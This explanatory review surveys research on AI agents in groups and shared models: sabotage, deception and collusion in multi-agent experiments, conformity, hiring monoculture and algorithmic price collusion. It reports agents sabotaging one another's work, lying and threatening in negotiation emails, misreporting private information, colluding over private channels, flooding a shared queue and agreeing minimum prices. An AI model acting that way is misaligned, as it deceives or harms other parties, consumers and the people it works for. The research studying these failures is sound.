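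The three users wanted contradictory things, so no agents could have satisfied them all, and the experiment cannot show good agents producing an avoidable failure. The sabotage was still misconduct by individual agents. Anthropic reported no runs with a single agent for comparison, so nobody can say how much the presence of other agents contributed. An agent working alone might react just as aggressively if, say, a faulty backup program kept undoing its changes.

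Agents that trade for different owners have opposed interests but can still strike deals that suit both sides. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes 20 runs of such a market, with agents negotiating by email. The researchers did nothing to provoke bad behaviour, but 12.6 per cent of the emails contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. The rate varied with how scarce supplies were and whom the agent was dealing with, and a model's commercial performance did not predict it. A comparison with agents working alone would make little sense here, since they would have no one to email.

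Changing one agent's instructions can sometimes end a deadlock. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 15 ways groups of agents can go wrong, mostly with three to ten runs of each version. In one simulation, three agents with conflicting cultural norms planned a festival, and a fourth summarised their positions. Two of three runs stalled. When the researchers told the fourth agent to propose compromises as well, all three runs reached agreement. But the fourth agent also scored how close the group was to agreeing, so it was judging the success of its own proposals.

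### Sharing a codebase

Agents can interfere with one another even when their instructions don't conflict. Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game together in 12 hours. Each agent worked on its own machine, and all of them shared a discussion forum and a code repository. To change the game, an agent submitted an edit to be merged into the main version.

Groups of 80 agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents combined a high merge rate with real work on shared files. The resulting games were poor in every case, and it made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles, appointed one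 agent as chief executive or left the agents to organise themselves.

This tests competence more than alignment, since an unmerged change wastes effort but doesn't betray anyone. Still, it shows that a group can score well without cooperating. Anyone who counted only the merged changes would think Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview were well coordinated.

Groups did better on work that did not depend on what the other agents produced. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a forum to share and review their findings. Agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, while separate agents that could not communicate found 21. The group used about four times as much computation, measured in units of text, and searched more of the code. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per unit of computation. Only 12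 flaws turned up in both searches, so each method found some that the other missed.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A group can also fail because its members cannot pool what they know, even if they want the same thing and don't get in one another's way. Psychologists test this with a "hidden profile". Suppose four people are choosing between two houses. All four know the same few facts in favour of the first house, and each also knows one fact that the others don't. Together, these extra facts make the second house clearly better, but the group will discover this only if its members share them and take them seriously.

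Anthropic gave problems like this to groups of four agents, who discussed them and then voted, 400 times for each model. A majority chose the better option in about 85 per cent of the Mythos 5 groups, but in only 17 to 36 per cent of the groups using other models. If all four agents had voted by tossing a coin, at least three would have chosen the better option 31 per cent of the time, so discussion helped the other models' groups little and in some cases probably hurt them. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time, whichever model it used.

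This comparison avoids several of the other experiments' difficulties. The agents had a single, achievable goal, and the solo runs showed that the model could reason from the facts to the answer. The solo runs didn't test whether the model could recognise that a fact only it knew was decisive, or give due weight to such a fact from another agent. Mythos 5's result suggests that better models can learn to do this.

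Anthropic warns that making agents more trusting would not solve the problem, because they would be easier to deceive. In another of its tests, an agent relied on four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent's decisions were worse when that rate was higher, although newer models were better at working out which source to ignore.

A confident agent can also lead others to disregard good evidence. Huang and colleagues set up a chain of five agents to plan a patient's treatment. The second agent applied medical guidelines and reached the right plan. The third played a senior doctor whom the researchers had scripted to be biased and recommend the wrong plan. When the researchers told the last two agents that this doctor was highly experienced but might be mistaken, the chain chose the wrong plan in all ten runs. Without that description, it chose the right plan in all ten. The last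 two agents failed to correct the error, but the researchers had introduced it deliberately and given them a reason to trust the doctor.

Their test of majority pressure is harder to interpret. Seven agents that relied on popular sources and three that relied on specialist ones assessed a false news story, and another agent summarised their findings. In six of ten runs, the summarising agent declared the story true. Huang and colleagues suggest that it gave in to the majority. But in four of those six runs, more agents had called the story fake than true. The summarising agent was not following most of the other agents in those four runs, though it may have been swayed by how popular the story was.

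*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* studies majority pressure on a larger scale, with nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical simulation there are 50 agents, each of which holds one of two opinions. At each step the researchers pick an agent at random, show it a list of the others' opinions and ask which one it wants to support. They describe the state of the group by m, which is the number of agents holding the first opinion minus the number holding the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split, and 1 or −1 if everyone agrees. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion closely follows

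P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's bias towards the first opinion regardless of the majority. Physicists use the same equation for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others and with an outside magnetic field.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.2. If the group is evenly split, an agent picks the first opinion 69 per cent of the time, and the group drifts that way. But if 90 per cent of the agents hold the second opinion, so that m is −0.8, an agent picks the first only 8 per cent of the time. The group then stays with the opinion that the model leans against. It can get stuck like this if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

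h* = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is about 0.27, so a group whose agents had a leaning of 0.3 would always return to the opinion they favoured.

The share of opinion pairs that fell below the limit was more than 60 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and about 30 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The researchers then started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the side that the model leaned against. The formula correctly distinguished the pairs for which the group stayed on that side from those for which it recovered.

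Temporary pressure on a group of agents can have a lasting effect. On one question about gender, the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50. The group switched sides and did not switch back after the added agents were removed. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 such agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present.

"Misaligned" here means only that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would reach from an even split, whatever that opinion is. The opinion pairs include cats versus dogs and mandatory versus voluntary voting, where neither side violates any obvious standard. The researchers also estimated each model's leaning from its answers in these groups, not from a safety test it took alone.

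The agents had no memory, were not told their own previous opinion and could not give reasons, and the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. An agent that has little more than a list of other agents' views has little reason to go against it. The study gives good evidence that such groups can get stuck on one opinion and be tipped into another, but weak evidence that agents with firm values would abandon them.

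### Private conversations

In the experiments on conformity, every agent could see what the others thought. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2026) tested what happens when two agents can also talk privately. The agents worked together on tasks such as moving patients between hospitals, dividing up software jobs or scheduling meetings. In each run, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. They compared these runs with ones in which all the agents used one public channel, and made this comparison ten times for each of 19 models.

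A language model scored the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average score by 0.51. The researchers also measured how much more the pair gained from the final decisions than the other agents did. This advantage grew by an average of 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the data are consistent with no effect. It grew with 11 of the 19 models, but about half would show an increase by chance if the channel had no effect.

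The private conversations were not always sinister. In one, an agent says which job it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair both secrecy and more room to communicate, and that their experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two. In a longer test with GPT-4.1-mini, the pair did gain a measurable advantage, but the researchers had chosen that model because it showed a large effect in the first round. The results support the claim that private channels change what agents say to each other, but not yet the claim that most models will use them to cheat other agents.

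The effect on behaviour is clearer when an agent has private information and a reason to misuse it. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones, only one of which could see a map of valuable and hazardous squares. It had to report the values to the other drone, which chose first. The researchers told both drones to put the team's score first and their own second. The informed drone misreported values in all eight runs, with an average of 56 per cent misreported. The researchers did not run a version without the personal score, so the experiment cannot show whether the drone was selfish or just unreliable at passing on numbers.

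*When Agents Collude* (2026) compares groups with single agents in a simulation of insider trading. The groups were more likely to misbehave, and more likely to stick to a false account when questioned about it afterward. Training the agents to be honest on unrelated material substantially reduced both problems. At least in this case, improving the individual agents also improved the group.

### The group, the task or the agents?

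Psychologists have long debated how much of a person's behaviour comes from character and how much from the situation. Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, argue that research on groups of AI agents should study how the two combine. When a group of agents does harm, at least three explanations are possible, and more than one may be true: being in a group made the agents behave worse, the task was contradictory, or the agents were already flawed.

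The evidence that grouping agents causes failures comes mainly from the consultancy and hidden-profile experiments, in which the same model did much better alone. But an agent that joins a group usually gets different instructions too, which can make the comparison misleading, as an experiment by Huang and colleagues showed. They gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city whose name is shared by several places. Working alone, it always asked what the user meant, but as the first agent in a chain that booked travel or placed trades, it never asked in three runs of each of four versions. The first agent reads the request before any other agent has acted, so the others could not have influenced it. The more likely cause is its role, which was to turn requests into instructions for other agents.

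The same doubt applies to Shen's consultancies. An agent asked only for financial projections might ignore the ethics of the plan even if it worked alone. Researchers could test this by giving a single agent the same narrow brief. If it did just as badly, the cause would be how the work was divided rather than how the agents interacted. Either way, the organisation would produce the harmful plan, and testing the model on the whole task would not reveal the danger.

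Contradictory instructions guarantee that someone will be disappointed, but they don't determine how the agents behave once that becomes clear. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 received the same contradictory instructions, and one almost always reached a truce while the other usually did not, so the difference must come from the models.

If the failures came from flaws in the individual agents, better models should do better in groups, and often they did. Opus 4.5 nearly closed two of the three gaps between single agents and organisations, and Mythos 5 solved most of the hidden profiles. But the older models had scored close to 100 per cent on the hidden-profile problems when they worked alone with all the facts. Their weakness appeared only in groups, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have had no reason to suspect it. Both the model and the arrangement contributed to the failure, since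 a better model mostly overcame it and giving one agent all the facts removed it.

Separating the explanations therefore requires experiments that change the model and the arrangement independently. Shen and colleagues did this on a small scale by running two models both alone and in organisations. Their news task is the best candidate for a group effect that better training does not remove, since Opus 4.5 behaved better than Opus 4.1 in both conditions but the gap between the conditions stayed at 0.142. This evidence comes from one task and two models, both of which have since been superseded.

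## What changes when many organisations use the same or similar models?

AI systems can also fail together without communicating. When many organisations use the same or very similar models, their mistakes tend to affect the same people. Researchers call this shared reliance a *monoculture*, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease.

In a hypothetical example, three employers each screen applications with an AI system that wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified applicants, and 1,000 qualified people apply to all three. If the systems' errors are independent, all three employers will reject, on average, one of these people (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000). If the employers all use the same model, and it sees the same application each time, all three will reject 100 of them on average.

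| Employers that wrongly reject the applicant | Applicants, independent errors | Applicants, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Whether the employers share a model or use separate ones, they make 300 wrong rejections in total and each system has an error rate of 10 per cent, so testing one model's accuracy would not reveal the difference. With a shared model, more people receive no rejections, but the number of qualified people rejected by every employer rises from one to 100, because applying elsewhere no longer gives them a second chance.

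The harm here depends on the arrangement, although a perfect model would do no harm however many employers used it. As with the agents on the shared service, whether each system counts as aligned depends on the target. Each system meets a target that allows 10 per cent errors, but not a target of rejecting no qualified applicant.

### Do real systems fail the same people?

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. A ratio of 1 means that no more people are failed by every system than would be expected by chance. In the hiring example, the ratio for the shared model is 100.

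They then trained simple prediction models on German credit records and US census data. The census models predicted whether a person had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. Some sets of models shared a training sample, while others used separate samples from the same source. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, but the models that shared a sample usually failed the same people more often. In the census data, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups and higher for individuals, so an audit that only compared groups would have missed most of the effect.

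Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had less consistent effects. In spotting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on a shared foundation model failed together less than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to nine commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It compared three systems on each of 11 datasets. The table shows the results for four of these datasets. The expected rate of joint failure is the product of the three systems' error rates.

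| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of text (YELP) | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Sentiment of text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Some of this excess would occur even if the systems had nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain the pattern only if about a quarter of the inputs were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They also found faces that all three systems got wrong even though most human labellers agreed on the emotion. Shared training data or components might explain the rest, but the companies disclosed too little about their systems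 for anyone to check.

### Language models make similar mistakes

Using a language model from a different company gives an employer a less independent judgement than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

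When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree more often than if they picked wrong answers at random. This may also partly explain why more accurate models agree more, since the mistakes they still make are likely to be the plausible ones.

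Correlated errors limit what anyone can gain by consulting more models. If the errors of N forecasters all have correlation ρ with one another, averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model on a set of 50 questions. Ten copies are then worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and even a million would be worth less than 1.5. A market of ten agents got 67.6 per cent of the questions right and a single agent got 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error.

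Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate real résumés against job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a market in which each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked people at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If they all used the same model, 75 per cent would get none. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20 per cent got none, which is far fewer than with a single model but far more than with random ranking. Some of the people left out may have been unsuited to the job.

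### Evidence from hiring and lending

The largest body of field evidence comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 people who already did the job, then used it to decide which applicants to recommend. The paper treats applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers receiving thousands of applications would rarely consider them.

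Forty-two of the models served more than one employer. Models built for different jobs could also make mistakes about the same applicant, because they used many of the same games, and an applicant could play each game only once every 330 days. Someone who played badly one day might have that result count against them with several employers for almost a year.

Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation. The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3 per cent of these people would have got no recommendation. Among people who applied for ten jobs, the share was 4 per cent, again higher than expected by chance, but only 522 people were in this group. The problem affected a minority of applicants, since 84 per cent applied for only one job through pymetrics.

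At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 of its models to see whether anyone would be rejected by all of them. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Nobody applies for 495 jobs, so the researchers also simulated people applying only for jobs that shared applicants with the ones they had actually sought. These people needed 25 applications to bring their risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

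The records don't show how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs. Accurate models would also repeatedly reject the same weak candidates, so the study shows that rejections overlap but not how many were mistakes.

*Credit Scores* (2024) shows that a score used by many US lenders predicts default less well for young, low-income and minority borrowers. A better model using the same kind of information improved predictions most for these groups, so the errors were partly avoidable. But the study did not track whether lenders repeatedly refused the same people.

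### How a more accurate model can make everyone's hiring worse

Monoculture can hurt employers as well as applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both, then hires the highest-ranked person still available. They proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does best to use a more accurate algorithm, but the two would hire better people overall if both used their less accurate recruiters.

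In one example, a firm has three candidates, one strong and two equally weak. Its recruiters rank the strong candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and last 20 per cent. The algorithm does better, ranking the strong candidate first 70 per cent of the time, second 15 per cent and last 15 per cent.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices and miss the strong candidate only when it ranks her last, which happens 15 per cent of the time. If both rely on recruiters, the firm that hires first overlooks her 40 per cent of the time. The second firm's recruiters then choose between her and one remaining rival, and they prefer the rival 30 per cent of the time. Both firms miss her only 12 per cent of the time (40 per cent of 30 per cent), because the second firm gets a fresh opinion instead of the algorithm's second choice.

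The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the strong candidate, with the first firm's chance listed first.

| | Second firm uses recruiters | Second firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First firm uses recruiters | 44%, 44% | 40.5%, 50.5% |
| First firm uses the algorithm | 50.5%, 40.5% | 42.5%, 42.5% |

Each firm improves its own chances by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each firm's chance falls from 44 per cent to 42.5 per cent. The incentives are the same as for the agents that overused a shared service, but here the firms lose the benefit of independent judgement. They would do better sharing the algorithm than relying on their recruiters if it ranked the strong candidate last less than 12 per cent of the time.

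The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated are modest. In one example with three candidates, total quality was about 4 per cent lower with the algorithm, and in an example with three firms the difference was about 0.2 per cent. The result also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under one standard model of these errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under others a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Overall welfare in these models means the quality of the people hired, so who gets a job can change a lot even when the loss is small.

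### Copies that act alike

Agents built on one model can make the same choices as well as the same errors. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on its fantasy-game project, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When it asked another group to each create something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program. The agents in this group could talk to one another, but those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

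Duplicated demands on a limited resource can do a lot of damage, unlike duplicated names. Anthropic also had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, without giving them any other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Similarity may have made this worse, since every agent arrived at the same tactic. But each agent had an incentive to flood the queue whatever the others did, so a varied group might have flooded it too. Anthropic reported no run with a mixture of models for comparison.

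Similarity can also help. In the driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues, identical copies of a model blocked the ambulance far less often than copies trained on different rules. Acting alike helps in situations like this, where agents need to match one another, but hurts when they need to spread out.

### Compared with what?

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the danger of monoculture. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however employers screen them. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that a shared algorithm changes who misses out, but not how many. A shared algorithm can even benefit applicants. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, people who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms used one model, because several firms wanted the same people and those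 people could choose. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when firms shared a model, and seven times as likely when firms ranked people at random.

This is a good reply when the number of places is fixed, but many decisions do not involve dividing a fixed supply. For example, if every diagnostic system misses the same tumour, no other patient gets a correct diagnosis as a result.

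Human judgements aren't independent of each other either. Hedden and Raghavan point out that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But on the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

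Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics records with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was about what independent decisions would produce. This suggests that ordinary screening is more varied than screening by one vendor. However, the researchers had designed the fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, so even recruiters working separately would turn down many of the same people.

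Another advantage of a shared model is that its owner can correct it once for everyone. In the opening example, one repair could help all 100 applicants. Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to find in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many. But pooling results across jobs can hide bias. pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built, and when its researchers pooled the results for all jobs, they found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under US guidelines. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each job separately, they found that for about 11 per cent of positions, the models recommended Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most favoured group.

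Similar models with different owners are harder to correct. Toups and colleagues found that when one of the commercial systems they studied improved, only 10 per cent of its gains, on average, were on inputs that both its rivals got wrong, although such inputs had made up 27 per cent of its earlier errors. One update to Amazon's system fixed 78 cases that all three systems had failed but created 78 new ones. Kathleen Creel, a co-author, warned in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that providers may not know their systems are all failing the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) identifies conditions under which retraining on the same data barely reduces shared errors, and only more data reduces them substantially.

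Organisations could instead combine many models into one shared model. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of many independent estimates hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own estimate, and both did better than firms sharing a single estimate. But someone would have to pay to collect that information. Hedden and Raghavan are more worried that a shared system will stop learning. If it underrates a certain kind of candidate, nobody hires such people, so nobody discovers the mistake. Firms with separate systems are more likely to hire different kinds of people and discover such mistakes.

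Copies of a model may behave less alike in real use than in experiments. Anthropic expects this, because agents will have different backgrounds and will not all run on its models. The pymetrics simulation partly supports this, since models trained for different jobs disagreed enough for every applicant to get some recommendations. But a job applicant gives each employer the same résumé or game results. A model that misjudges her is likely to go wrong on that part of the input, which stays the same even when employers give the model different instructions.

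## Do pricing algorithms raise prices without any agreement between sellers?

Pricing algorithms can raise prices without any agreement between sellers. Researchers have repeatedly seen this in simulated markets, and changes in profit margins at German petrol stations are consistent with it. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. They worried about it long before AI, because sellers who can see one another's prices may not need to communicate to keep them high.

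### When holding back pays

Suppose two shops sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 a unit. Every day, 100 buyers each want one unit and will pay up to 20 for it. They go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Economists call this a Bertrand game. If both shops charge 20, each sells 50 units and makes a profit of 500. A shop that cuts its price to 19.99 gets all 100 buyers and makes 999. If the shops competed for only one day, each would have a reason to undercut the other until the price fell to about 10, the competitive price, and both made little or no profit.

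Now suppose they meet every day, and each charges 20 until the other undercuts it, then charges 10 for ever. Undercutting earns nearly 1,000 once and nothing afterwards. Whether it is worth doing depends on the *discount factor* δ, which is the value today of 1 earned tomorrow. Earning 500 every day is worth

500 + 500δ + 500δ² + … = 500/(1 − δ)

Holding back is at least as good as undercutting if 500/(1 − δ) ≥ 1,000, so δ ≥ ½. A shop would prefer to undercut only if it valued tomorrow's profit at less than half of today's, and few businesses are that impatient.

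High prices are harder to sustain with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the high-price profit but could still take the whole market for a day by undercutting the others. With n sellers, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 1/n, which is two-thirds for three sellers and seven-eighths for eight. Slow reactions also make high prices harder to sustain. If the other shop takes k days to respond, the undercutter earns nearly 1,000 on each of those days, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of this delay, so it makes high prices easier to sustain.

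However, two shops that always charge 10 are also in equilibrium, and so are shops that settle on almost any price in between. The arithmetic shows that a high price can last once the shops have reached it, but not that two programs with no contact would ever reach it.

### Programs that learn to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that they can. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each seller's program had 15 possible prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous round, which gives 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, it kept an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit. After every round it updated the estimate it had just used:

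new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the program gives to new experience. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually came to rely on their estimates. Nobody told them to collude, and they could not communicate.

The two products differed slightly, so even competing sellers would have charged about 47 per cent above cost, and a monopolist about twice that mark-up. Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had moved from the competitive level (0 per cent) to the monopoly level (100 per cent). This profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent, depending on how the programs learned. In the game with two shops, a gain of 85 per cent would mean each shop earned 425 a day, as if both charged 18.50.

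Several checks count against the possibility that prices were high only because the programs had failed to discover that undercutting is profitable. When one program cut its price, the other responded with cuts of its own, and prices then climbed gradually back. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, profits fell close to the competitive level. They also lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the roughly 0.4 needed to sustain restraint in this market. The profit gain dropped to 16 per cent, of which about 12 points could come from the gaps between the available prices.

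The main weakness is that the programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle with mid-range settings. That would be about eight years for a firm that changed its prices every five minutes, although the programs began to raise prices much earlier.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect in a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record showed which stations had bought it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

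A station might buy the software for reasons that also affect its margins, such as a new competitor nearby, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions by the brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station, to isolate the software's effect.

After adoption, margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted an algorithm. In the working paper that preceded the published article, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent on average where there was competition. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if one adopted, and rose by 28 per cent if both did. These are changes in the station's margin, not in the price at the pump, so on a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent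 rise would be a little over 2 cents.

Stations without competitors did not gain from adopting the software, and neither did stations whose competitors had not adopted it. Both should have gained if the software only helped to predict demand, so the results suggest that it weakened competition. But the researchers could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether it had learned to punish price cuts, as Q-learning did, or kept prices up in some other way.

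### Language models that set prices

Language models can set prices without a long training period, which removes the main practical objection to the Q-learning result. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. In each of 300 rounds, each agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices along with its own sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion, retaliation or that the competitor was a machine.

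The experiment compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other noted that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. Agents given the first version also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so the difference in prices did not come from a difference in knowledge.

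To find out why the agents avoided cutting prices, Fish and colleagues read the notes the agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid, and more of these came from agents given the first version of the prompt. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with one of these sentences, the agent chose a substantially higher price. This is good evidence that such thoughts raise prices, but they appeared so rarely in the notes that they may explain only part of the effect. In some runs prices even rose above the monopoly level, which reduces both sellers' profits and looks more like excessive caution than skilful collusion.

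Anthropic ran a pricing game in 2026 with three to eight agents that paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, which would be price-fixing among human managers. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also describes this as collusion.

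Matching prices alone don't establish this, because competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price. We would need to know how far the price was above cost, but Anthropic didn't publish the game's price levels or the number of runs. The result is consistent with the findings by Fish and colleagues but adds little independent evidence. Similar agents also don't always cooperate. In another Anthropic game, where agents could talk but each had an incentive to betray the others, they all chose the same strategy, betrayed one another at the same time and lost most of what they could have earned.

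Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* describes an experiment in which firms run by language models came to specialise in different products without communicating directly.

### High prices without threats

In all the explanations so far, sellers keep prices high because they expect a price cut to provoke retaliation. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proved that a regulator could not solve the problem of high prices just by banning algorithms that retaliate.

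Suppose that one of the two shops uses a *no-regret* algorithm, which in the long run earns about as much as the best single price would have earned in hindsight. Many standard learning methods have this property. The second shop ignores the first and tosses a coin every day, charging 14 for heads and 20 for tails. The first shop's best price is 19.99, which gets all the buyers on half of the days and earns an average of about 500 a day. A price of 13.99 would get them every day but earn only 399 a day. The algorithm therefore settles on 19.99. The second shop gets the buyers on the other days and earns an average of 200 a day. Buyers pay about 17 on average, although the competitive price is 10.

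The second shop's prices don't depend on what the first shop does, so it isn't threatening anyone. If it undercut the first shop by charging 19.98 every day, the algorithm would learn to charge 19.97, and the second shop would sell nothing.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that prices stay within a constant factor of the monopoly price when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers share in the profits. The researchers also found a pair of strategies that keeps prices near the monopoly level without encoding threats, and neither seller would gain by switching strategies alone.

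Calvano and colleagues define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments, so by their definition the coin-tossing shop is not colluding, even though its customers pay the high price. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) proposes an audit that checks whether each seller could have earned more by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, taking its competitor's prices as given. This audit does not rely on finding threats. The second shop would fail it, because against a competitor charging 19.99 it could have earned 998 a day by charging 19.98. If every seller passes a test of this kind, prices must end up competitive. The regulator has to audit all of them, because auditing only the first shop would find nothing wrong.

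### Do the results carry over to real markets?

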